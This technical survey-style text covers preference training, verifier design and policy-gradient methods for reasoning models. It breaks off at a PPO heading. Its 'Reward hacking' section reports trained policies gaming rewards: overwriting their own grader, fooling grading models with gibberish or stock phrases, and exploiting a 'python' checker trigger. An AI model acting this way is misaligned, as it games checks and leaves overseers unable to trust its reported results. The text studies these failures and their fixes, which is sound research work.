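When a judge has compared only the answers, the DPO loss should use the answers' log-ratios. Computing these requires each answer's marginal likelihood, which is the joint probability of trace and answer summed over all possible traces. This sum is intractable, so developers use the joint probability of one sampled trace and its answer instead.

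The log-ratio for an answer can differ widely from the log-ratio for a single trace that reaches it. Of the four traces for 29 + 57, the sound trace A, with probability 0.10, and the flawed trace B, with 0.05, give the answer 86. Suppose training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B. The probability of 86 then rises from 0.15 to 0.225, a log-ratio of +0.41. A developer who used only one sampled trace would calculate +0.69 from A or −0.69 from B.

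Zhu and colleagues measured this kind of noise by sampling five responses to each question. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the variance of a response's log-probability was about ten times as high with traces as without them.

Their method, Bias-Variance Optimized Preference Optimization (BVPO), adds pairs without traces. The prompt opens and immediately closes the reasoning section, so the model answers at once, and the scoring model ranks these answers in the same way. Each training step mixes the two DPO gradients:

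$$g = \alpha\, g_{\text{trace}} + (1 - \alpha)\, g_{\text{empty}}.$$

The empty-trace gradient has no noise from trace sampling, but it is biased because it ignores the reasoning. All the experiments set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which cuts the variance due to trace sampling to a quarter. Zhu and colleagues also prove that the best $\alpha$ gives a total error no larger than either gradient alone. Computing this $\alpha$ requires the true gradient, so the proof does not guarantee that 0.5 is a good choice.

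They trained three models on prompts from general conversation. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are chat tests in which a judging model compares responses with those of an older GPT-4 model. The table gives win rates for these and average accuracy on six mathematics tests, all in percent:

| | 7B | 1.5B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance with traces relative to without | 10.2 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 with traces, DPO | 18.3 | 6.4 | 48.9 |
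| AlpacaEval 2 with traces, BVPO | 26.1 | 8.6 | 50.6 |
| Arena-Hard without traces, DPO | 17.7 | 7.2 | 61.6 |
| Arena-Hard without traces, BVPO | 24.5 | 8.0 | 66.8 |
| Mathematics, before training | 60.5 | 44.7 | 74.7 |
| Mathematics, DPO | 61.0 | 47.8 | 75.2 |
| Mathematics, BVPO | 62.3 | 48.7 | 76.1 |

BVPO's largest gains are 7.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, 6.8 on Arena-Hard and 4.0 in mathematics. The mathematics gain is measured against the untrained model, and plain DPO accounts for 3.1 of the 4.0 points. On AlpacaEval 2, the gain over DPO is largest where traces added the most variance, which fits the explanation. A simpler possible cause of the Arena-Hard gains is that BVPO, unlike DPO, trained the models to answer without a trace.

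### Why the chosen trace needs a likelihood term

For problems with known answers, a checker can make the pairs. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, repeated this procedure on Llama-2-70B-Chat, a model from Meta:

1. The current model writes 30 solutions to each GSM8K problem.
2. A program sorts them by whether the final answer is right. If none is right, the human-written solution takes the place of a right one.
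3. The program forms ten pairs per problem, each with a right solution as the chosen response and a wrong one as the rejected response.
4. The model trains on the pairs, and the result becomes both the starting point and the reference model for the next round.

The loss adds the average negative log-likelihood of the chosen response, which has $T^+$ tokens, to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\lambda}{T^+} \log \pi_\theta(o^+ \mid x).$$

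The same approach worked on the science questions of ARC-Challenge and the competition problems of MATH. The scores are accuracies in percent:

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on chosen responses | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on chosen responses, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with likelihood term, one round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
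| DPO with likelihood term, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

During plain DPO on GSM8K, the log-probability of the chosen solutions fell, but that of the rejected solutions fell faster, so the margin between them kept growing. With the likelihood term added, the chosen solutions became more likely. SFT also made the chosen solutions it trained on more likely, but it raised the log-probability of the rejected ones almost as much.

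The chosen and rejected traces for a problem share much of their wording, and the same network produces both, so lowering the probability of the rejected trace can also lower that of the chosen one. Log-probabilities also have more room to fall than to rise. A token with a probability of 0.97 can gain at most 0.03 nats, but it can lose any amount. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones. When both become less likely, the lost probability goes to other responses, and the preference pair does not ensure that these are any good.

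The likelihood term starts with less weight than the DPO term, but the gap narrows during training. Pang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\lambda$ to 1. For a solution of 200 tokens, the likelihood term then pushes the chosen log-probability up with a weight of 0.005, against 0.05 from DPO at the start. DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows, and at a margin of 3 it is also about 0.005. In addition, DPO's upward push on the chosen solution and downward push on the rejected one partly cancel on wording that both share. For a trace of 10,000 tokens, the likelihood term would have a weight of only 0.0001 at the same setting, so a $\lambda$ that works for short solutions may be too small for long ones.

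Further rounds helped partly because the model had changed, not just because they supplied more pairs. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised the GSM8K score from 73.1% to 74.8%, but running a second round instead raised it to 78.0%. The fourth round added only half a point. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 5,000 by the third round because the model had stopped giving wrong answers to many of the questions.

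As with STaR, some of the chosen traces for multiple-choice questions must have reached the correct answer by luck. Pang and colleagues consider the method robust to this because accuracy still rose. But higher accuracy doesn't show whether the traces became sounder, since both training and testing checked only final answers.

### Pairs that differ in one step

Training on a whole-trace pair also penalizes the correct steps of the rejected trace. Suppose the chosen trace for 29 + 57 begins with 20 + 50 = 70, and the rejected one is trace C, which begins with 9 + 7 = 16 and later omits the carry. DPO lowers the probability of both C's correct first line and the omission.

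If both traces begin with the same text, its probability appears in both log-ratios and cancels. Only the continuations are left. With $s$ for the shared text and $a^+$ and $a^-$ for the two next steps, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid x, s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid x, s)}\right).$$

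In the example, $s$ would be "9 + 7 = 16, write 6", $a^+$ would be "carry 1", and $a^-$ would be "2 + 5 = 7".

In Step-DPO, as *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes it, training changes only the first wrong step after a correct beginning, which requires finding that step. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), Step-DPO relies on stronger language models to find wrong steps, while other methods use values from a tree search. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) labels each step by sampling at least eight continuations from it and checking their final answers.

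*CPL* (2024) argues that looking for the first error explores too few of the possible traces. It compares alternative plan steps and gives more weight to pairs whose estimated values differ more. *GPO* (2025) also ranks continuations of a shared beginning by estimated value. It scored 1 to 7 points above whole-trace DPO on seven tests.

*Chain of Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) builds preference pairs without known answers. The model proposed ten candidates for each next step, judged whether each was likely to help, and continued from the best five. After the search, the method labelled each step on the selected path as chosen and the alternatives at the same point as rejected. On Fever, a fact-checking test, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 45.8% before training, 47.5% after SFT on the selected paths and 53.2% after training on the pairs. The tree search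 itself scored 47.3% and took more than 50 times as long to produce an answer.

This scheme can reject a sound step just because the search finished on a different path. The self-assessment may also give high scores to steps that only look helpful. Average accuracy on seven datasets still improved by up to 4.3 points.

### Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model

Imitating a trace helps only if the trace is better than what the student already writes, but a preference pair can help even if both of its responses are worse, as long as the difference between them points in a useful direction. Geng and colleagues call this the delta learning hypothesis.

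In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After SFT on responses with three headings, it used 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it used 81.1 and turned almost every word into a heading. The model had learned from the pairs to use more headings, but not when to stop.

The hypothesis also held for general ability. The starting model was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that averaged 57.2% on 11 tests. Training it on pairs that ranked responses from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 above those from the 1.5-billion-parameter version raised its average to 63.4%. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data gave 63.0%, but creating that data required responses from much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgments. The average rose to 59.3% even when the chosen responses came from the 1.5-billion-parameter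 model, which itself averaged 45.8%.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier. They represent the student, two teachers and the ideal solution as directions in a space with many dimensions. If the better teacher points closer to the ideal, subtracting the worse teacher's direction from the better one's gives a direction that points partly toward the ideal. The teachers' errors add noise, but in many dimensions this noise rarely reinforces the student's own errors. If training runs too long, the student fits the noise.

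*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, applies the idea to long reasoning traces. For each of 200,000 prompts, its developers paired a trace from Qwen3-32B with one from the far weaker Qwen3-0.6B. More SFT on the stronger model's traces lowered the student's scores, while DPO on the pairs raised most of them. The developers filtered only the chosen traces, since errors in a rejected trace can make the contrast more useful. They also found that stopping training early was important.

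The recipe needed a change before it worked on a different kind of network. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. At first, DPO on the *Olmo 3* pairs made the model less accurate than the SFT model. DPO helped only after the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among the subnetworks.

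Preference training can make the student worse even when the chosen response is better than the rejected one. When Geng and colleagues paired responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 with responses from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter version, training lowered the student's average score. The log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that this drop is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the student's own, because training then makes good behavior less likely.

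### When style predicts the label

If every chosen response comes from one model and every rejected response from another, the policy can separate them by style. Curci and colleagues calculate how well a single feature, such as the use of bullet points, predicts which response is the chosen one. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of chosen responses and $p_r$ of rejected ones, the best guess from this feature alone is right with probability

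$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If 90% of the stronger model's responses and 30% of the weaker model's contain bullet points, guessing which model wrote a response from bullet points alone is right 80% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models does not change this. Overall figures can also hide shortcuts. If the stronger model uses bullet points more often than the weaker model in mathematics but less often in programming, the differences may cancel in the total, but a policy that recognizes the subject can still exploit both.

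They tested the effect on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Training on its original preference data, in which a judging model ranked responses from many models, raised its average score on four tests by 4.8 points. Training on data from single pairs of models lowered the score by 0.14 points on average. The loss already divided log-ratios by length, so correcting for length did not remove the problem. The original data used a judge as well as more models, but adding more models without a judge recovered part of the gain for most of the students tested.

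This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' result for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which averaged 55.0% when trained on pairs from two small Qwen models and 54.8% when trained on its original preference data. The two studies used different students and pairs, and neither isolates the cause. Both mainly used ordinary chat models, so they provide little evidence about how style shortcuts affect long traces.

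A shortcut can make training look unusually successful. With single-pair data, the policy separated chosen from rejected responses more often and by larger margins, but its test scores improved less or fell. Developers can check for a shortcut before training the policy by fitting a small classifier to style features alone. If the classifier can identify the chosen responses, the policy can learn the same shortcut.

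### When shorter traces win

Some developers deliberately include length in the preference to save computation. They sample several traces and choose the shortest with a correct answer. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *ChainPrune* that this often selects traces made of many terse fragments. In one example, one trace added four numbers in 13 steps and 242 tokens, while another took 6 steps and 348 tokens. Among correct traces with the fewest tokens, only 34% also had the fewest steps.

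They compared their own method with a length-based method from the Kimi 1.5 model, using a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Token counts are averages over correct answers:

| | Before training | Length-based method | ChainPrune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 AIME, accuracy | 54.8% | 51.3% | 58.3% |
| 2024 AIME, tokens | 7,346 | 6,144 | 5,688 |
| 2024 AIME, steps | 253 | 306 | 225 |
| LiveCodeBench, accuracy | 31.3% | 17.0% | 35.0% |
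| LiveCodeBench, tokens | 3,961 | 1,953 | 3,048 |

The length-based method halved the length of correct programming responses and cut the model's accuracy by almost half. The loss of accuracy depends on the model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the same method left programming accuracy unchanged at 14.6%.

ChainPrune merges steps with the same meaning across 16 sampled traces and chooses a correct path that is short in both tokens and steps as the preferred trace. The rejected trace is either correct but much longer, or wrong and longer. Training uses DPO with a likelihood term. In Pan and colleagues' comparison, this shortened the reasoning while maintaining its quality.

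The rejected trace is longer in every pair, so a policy could satisfy all of these preferences by writing shorter traces. The likelihood term counters this by training the policy to reproduce complete traces with correct answers.

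## Building the verifier

Preference training needs a checker only to decide which of two traces is better. In reinforcement learning, the checker's score is the reward, so the model also learns from the checker's mistakes. A false positive is a wrong response that passes, and a false negative is a correct response that fails. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of these errors and found that the type of error depends on what a checker tests and who built it.

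### Proof checkers and unit tests

The strictest verifiers are proof checkers such as Lean, whose core program accepts a proof only if it establishes the formal statement. Lean doesn't check whether that statement correctly translates the original problem, and a bad translation can be trivially true or impossible to prove. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that listed 4,833 defects, including such statements and loopholes in the surrounding software. In one pipeline that translated answers automatically before proving them, 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct.

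Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. A program that always returns 86 passes a test suite for addition whose only case is 29 + 57. When researchers expanded the tests 80-fold for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, measured pass@k fell by up to 28.9%. An audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, used an automated attacker, which found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks. The audit also found that 61.9% of tests written by language models were defective in the opposite way, rejecting the correct patch.

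### Matching a final answer

Most mathematics training uses an answer checker, which works in three steps. Suppose the reference answer is "180 minutes" and the model ends its response with "3 hours" in a box:

1. Extraction finds the final answer, here the contents of the box. If the model forgot the box, the checker may find nothing and reject a correct response.
2. Normalization removes differences in formatting, such as spaces and typesetting commands. This leaves "3hours" and "180minutes".
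3. The equivalence test compares the two. A comparison of characters rejects the answer. A symbolic comparison, which would recognize 1/2 and 0.5 as equal, also rejects it unless someone has written a rule for converting hours.

Dropping the units during normalization makes matters worse. The checker would still reject 3 against 180, and it would now accept "180 hours".

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use this pair of answers in *From Accuracy to Robustness* to illustrate the limits of hand-written rules. They tested three popular checkers on responses from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers. This share fell to 78% on the hardest mathematics set and below 60% on general science. It was also lower for stronger models, which solve more of the problems whose answers are hard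 to compare.

A checker's settings matter as much as the choice of software. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of mathematically identical rewrites. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

A hybrid checker recovers some of the rejected answers by passing them to a language model for a second check. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, this raised the trained policy's average score on six mathematics tests from 55.0% to 57.3% and increased training time by 25.7%. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise finds that a strong grading model matters most when answers are hard to verify.

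### Grading models and rubrics

A grading model can also replace the rules completely. In Gupta and Joshi's comparison on MATH500, a rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, while a language model had 33.6% and 16.2%. Other grading models have more false negatives than false positives. One reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

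Open-ended tasks have no single right answer to compare a response with, so developers write a rubric, a list of criteria that a grading model checks one at a time. For a medical question, one criterion might be that the response includes a question about current medication. The reward is typically the weighted share of criteria that the response meets.

Rubrics add a second source of error. Even a perfect grader will reward a poor response if the rubric omits what matters. In one medical experiment from the survey, a weak grader was wrong about 39% of the criteria it newly counted as met, and that share rose to 65% during training. A strong grader showed no such trend, yet judges working without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% of prompts. Writing the rubric with a reference answer at hand helps. Policies trained on such rubrics scored 35.9 on HealthBench,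 a medical test, while policies trained on rubrics written without one scored 32.0.

### How errors affect training

On a hard problem, even a verifier with a low false-positive rate can give many of its rewards to wrong responses. Suppose a policy has a pass rate of 0.05 and the verifier accepts every correct response and 2% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 50 are correct and earn a reward. Of the 950 wrong ones, 19 also earn a reward, so 19 of the 69 rewarded rollouts, or 28%, are wrong. At a pass rate of 0.5, only 2% of the rewarded rollouts would be wrong.

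Training can still succeed if these errors are random. Let $\rho^+$ be the false-positive rate and $\rho^-$ the false-negative rate. A right response then earns $1 - \rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. Training depends on the difference between them:

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

In the example, $J$ is 0.98, so the average signal is almost at full strength. The 19 mistaken rewards are spread over many different wrong traces, and the verifier would usually give each of those traces no reward if the model wrote it again.

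In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which lowers $J$ to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, so $J$ does not predict every outcome. False positives also do more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. In a programming experiment with $J$ at 0.3, the policy scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

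The result is very different if the 19 wrong rollouts share a feature that the model can produce at will. Every response with that feature then earns the full reward, and training makes it more common. Egashira and colleagues built an arithmetic checker that wrongly accepted responses containing the trigger "python". The policy trained against it ended with a pass rate of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for one trained against a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. We therefore can't tell much from a verifier's overall error rate about whether it is safe to train against.

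### Scoring the steps of a trace

An outcome reward cannot separate the sound trace A from the flawed trace B, however many rollouts the model samples, because it depends only on the answer and both end in 86. A process reward scores the trace as well. A very simple version executes every equation in the trace and adds the share that are true to the outcome reward:

| Trace | Equations | Share true | Outcome reward | Total |
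|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sound | 9 + 7 = 16; 2 + 5 + 1 = 8 | 2 of 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| B, flawed | 20 + 50 = 70; 9 + 7 = 15; 70 + 15 = 86 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 1.33 |
| C, wrong | 9 + 7 = 16; 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| D, wrong | 9 + 7 = 16; 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 1.00 |

With a KL penalty of strength 1, the total in the table makes A about 3.9 times as likely as B in the best policy, instead of twice as likely. The error in C and D is a missing carry, and their equations are all true, so this check can only supplement the answer check.

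Most reasoning steps are not equations, so a person or a model has to judge them. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark each step of model-written solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral. They used the resulting dataset of about 800,000 labels, PRM800K, to train a process reward model, which predicts whether each step is correct. Choosing the solution it scored highest among many attempts solved 78% of a sample of MATH problems, compared with 72% when a model trained only on final answers did the scoring. However, about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong, according to an estimate in Gupta and Joshi.

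Math-Shepherd (2024) replaces the human labels with estimates. A model completes the solution several times from each step, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the right answer. Using these scores as step rewards raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH.

Suppose that eight completions are sampled after each line of trace B. Seven reach 86 after "20 + 50 = 70", one does after "9 + 7 = 15", and all eight do after the last line, which already gives 86, so the scores are 0.88, 0.13 and 1.00. The error in the second line gets a low score, but the last line gets a perfect score even though it is also wrong, because the scores measure whether a step leads to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. Math-Shepherd also has a simpler rule that counts a step as good if any completion reaches the right answer, which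 would accept all three lines.

A learned process reward model is risky to use as a reward because the policy can learn to produce whatever the model scores highly. Gupta and Joshi describe one policy that lost 43% of its reward gain when researchers only rephrased its responses. In another case, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's GSM8K score fell from 71% to 31% during training against such a model.

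### Steps that a program can check

Recent work avoids a learned judge by making the model write steps in a form that a program can check. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* first fine-tunes a model on traces with a fixed template, so that simple rules can extract each claim. In chess, the claims include which piece a move captures and the chance of winning after it. A program scores each claim against the rules of chess or a chess engine, and the reward combines these scores with a score for the chosen move. Claims that the model still often gets wrong receive more weight.

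The same method works for the arithmetic in GSM8K solutions. These are results for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, in percent:

| Training | Right answers | True equations | Answers that match the trace's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 44.6 | 63.8 | 82.1 |
| Then outcome reward | 76.0 | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Then outcome and step rewards | 76.3 | 90.5 | 88.9 |

In chess, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the outcome reward chose the move its own trace rated highest in only 31% of positions, down from 98% after training on demonstrations. Step rewards restored this to 98.5%. In both subjects, step rewards hardly changed the number of right answers, but they made the traces more accurate and consistent, at least on the claims the program checked.

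*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean for logic problems that ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The model writes a separate argument for each possibility and includes a formal proof in the arguments for true and false. Lean checks the proofs, and each argument receives its own reward, which affects only the tokens in that argument. A valid proof can therefore earn credit even if the final answer is wrong. Average scores on six tests were 1.8% to 6.4% higher than those of the strongest competing methods, depending on the model. Some of this improvement may come from letting the model repair a rejected proof up to three times during testing.

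In *Think Like You Execute*, Thakur, Saxena and colleagues (2025) check explanations of code against a record of what the program did when it ran. Their software compares the variable values, changes and branches in each explanation with the record. It rejected about 30% of the samples, and they used the rest as demonstrations. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 18.3% to 44.9% at predicting program outputs, but the comparison is with the untrained model, so the gain also includes the general benefit of practicing the task.

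### Rewards from the likelihood of a reference answer

For long proofs and open-ended questions, there is often a reference answer but no program that can compare it with the model's. The policy can then supply the reward itself. The model writes a trace $z$, and a program calculates how likely the policy is to give the reference answer $y^\star$ next:

$$r(z) = \log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z).$$

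A trace earns more if it makes the reference answer less surprising. The model doesn't need to write an answer of its own.

Using the probability without the logarithm gives, on average, the same reward as a checker that demands an exact match. This reward works for short answers but fails for long ones. If each token of a 300-token proof has a probability of 0.90, the whole proof has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-14}$. A better trace that raises each token's probability to 0.91 raises the proof's probability to about $5 \times 10^{-13}$, which is still practically zero, but the log-probability rises by 3.3, which is a clear signal.

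Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared several such rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models. These are results for the Qwen model on MATH, with the perplexity of the reference answer in the last column:

| Reward | Accuracy, most likely tokens | Accuracy, sampled tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 |
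| Probability | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 |
| Average token probability | 57.4% | 47.3% | 1.97 |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 |

All four rewards work about equally well if the model always picks the most likely token. The log-probability heavily penalizes a model that is confidently wrong, so the model learns to spread some probability over every plausible answer. This lowers perplexity but makes sampled answers less accurate.

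On proofs, the log-probability reward matched ordinary fine-tuning on the reference proofs, with a perplexity of 3.04 for the Llama model in both cases. The probability reward left perplexity at its initial 3.62. But the log-probability reward also shortened the average trace from 474 tokens to 9, so the model practically stopped reasoning. Early in training, its shorter traces tended to make the reference answer more likely. A penalty for short traces preserved trace length but worsened the results.

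*Native Reasoning Models* identifies a different weakness in averaging the token probabilities. Easy tokens dominate the average, so an empty trace can score almost as well as a useful one. The paper's method gives more weight to tokens that are hard for the model to predict without a trace, and it rewards only traces that score higher than an empty one.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, connect the log-probability reward to the marginal likelihood. Its average over traces is a lower bound on the log-probability of the reference answer. It is the same bound as for an answer-conditioned sampler, but with the policy as its own sampler, so the KL term is zero. Their method, JEPO, tightens the bound by averaging the probabilities over a group of $n$ traces before taking the logarithm:

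$$\log \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z_i).$$

If the reference answer has a probability of 0.9 after one trace and 0.001 after another, the average of the logarithms is −3.51, while the logarithm of the average is −0.80. One bad trace therefore lowers the group's score less when the probabilities are averaged before taking the logarithm. The gradient also includes a term that trains the model to write the reference answer after its own traces.

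JEPO and reinforcement learning with an answer checker reached similar test accuracy on MATH with an 8-billion-parameter model, and JEPO was slightly ahead with a 70-billion-parameter one. On a harder dataset, the checker could not handle at least 40% of the training answers. JEPO could train on all the answers and scored slightly higher when a judging model helped with the grading, but it improved more slowly on the checker's score.

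Tang and colleagues found that models trained with JEPO gave held-out reference proofs a higher likelihood than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning did, at both sizes. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no such advantage, possibly because they trained for about a tenth as long and with smaller batches. Neither study tested whether the models could write valid proofs.

### Reward hacking and how to find it

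Reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task, is easiest to see in code. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy could overwrite the program that graded it. By the end of training, 99.9% of its responses did so or tried similar hacks, and only 1.2% of its programs were correct. Hacking can also look like an attempt at the task. Some models that were supposed to find the rule behind a set of examples instead listed each example's label, because the checker tested only the labels.

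In mathematics, policies usually exploit grading models. Huang and colleagues' policy learned to answer with a single "{" or long gibberish. In a study from the survey, a policy came to answer with only the words "Thought Process:" in 94% of its responses, and the grading model accepted them as correct.

The training reward rises when a model exploits the verifier, so it can't be used to detect the problem. Huang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o, which played no part in training, grade responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. After about 450 iterations, the training reward jumped while GPT-4o's score fell steeply. An ordinary accuracy test missed the weakness because the verifier, which had been fine-tuned for grading, was more accurate than the original model on a fixed set of responses. Direct attacks exposed it. Misleading phrases at the start of an answer fooled the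 fine-tuned verifier 35% of the time, up from 22% before fine-tuning.

A held-out grader can fail too. In one study from the survey, policies learned to fool both the training judge and the supposedly more reliable judge used to evaluate them. A gap between training and held-out scores also isn't always a sign of hacking. In another study, weak unit tests inflated the training reward without affecting held-out accuracy, and the policy did not learn to exploit them further.

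Several repairs have measured effects:

| Repair | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Use a grading model that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning | Training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score | Huang and colleagues |
| Fine-tune the grading model on known triggers | Average false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, but new triggers still worked 9% to 31% of the time | Gupta and Joshi |
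| Secure the grading software for tool-using agents | Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no loss of task success | Gupta and Joshi |
| Reduce the credit for responses whose internal activations resemble hacking | Hacking fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and correct programs rose from 1.2% to 12.0% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Replace the faulty checker with a trusted one on every second step | Prevented collapse, but the policy kept producing the trigger | Gupta and Joshi |

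Researchers have tested each of these on only one task or a few models. Hacking can also originate in the demonstrations, before reinforcement learning. In one experiment, 1.2% of the demonstration traces contained hacks, and two of six models trained on the demonstrations began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Filtering the demonstrations with a reliable check removed the problem.

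### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information. Shao and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarize, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and raised its MATH500 score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and most of the Qwen gains disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

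This is surprising because updates from random rewards should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues suspected that the cause was clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Clipping may favor habits the model already has, in this case reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the effect of clipping is too small and that stronger models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

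*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the apparent gain to contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of 54.6% of MATH500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the gain also came from adapting to the prompt format. Qwen scored far worse with its official chat template than without it, and training mostly brought it back up to its score without the template.

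Contamination cannot fully explain why random rewards improve performance, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two checkpoints of an OLMo 2 model, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when the training data included more task-focused text. Both were trained on the same responses with the same random rewards. On the later checkpoint's responses, the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The quality of the responses cannot explain this difference, so part of the cause must lie in the model being trained.

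In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens. A later checkpoint still improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% if the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but it hardly changed without it. They conclude that random rewards can bring out skills a model already has but does not reliably use. But the effect is erratic. The 68.5% was the best of 32 runs, and average gains in the shared-response experiment were far below the best.

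These results make it harder to judge any new reward, because 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. To show that a verifier helped, developers need to compare it with random rewards, use more than one family of models, and test on problems written after the models' training data were collected.

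## Reinforcement learning against the verifier

A verifier scores a finished rollout, and training turns that score into changes in token probabilities. Most current methods start from the same gradient formula but differ in how they scale it, how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy, and which problems they emphasize.

### From a score to a gradient

The aim is to raise the policy's average reward, which is the sum of $\pi_\theta(o \mid x)\, r(o)$ over all possible responses $o$. The verifier is an ordinary program with no gradient of its own, so only the probabilities depend on the model's parameters. Using $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$ again,

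$$\nabla \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\, r(o) = \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\, r(o)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(o)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\right].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own rollouts, so developers can estimate it by sampling. They multiply the log-probability gradient of each rollout by its reward and take the mean. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 as REINFORCE. With rewards of 1 and 0, it is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the correct rollouts, except that the model keeps generating new rollouts as it learns.

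The gradient estimate is noisy. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from each reward reduces the noise and gives each rollout the weight $r - b$, called its advantage. The average gradient doesn't change, because equally weighted pushes toward the model's own samples cancel on average, provided that $b$ does not depend on the rollout it is applied to. If the pass rate is 0.9, the average squared weight without a baseline is 0.9. With a baseline of 0.9, right rollouts have a weight of +0.1 and wrong ones −0.9, so the average squared weight falls to 0.09.

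This tenfold reduction carries over to the gradient only if right and wrong rollouts move the model about equally. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that wrong responses are often longer, so the average reward is not always the best baseline. A baseline that is consistently too low does more harm because it makes advantages positive on average, which may steer training toward poor responses, according to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026).

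### PPO and GRPO

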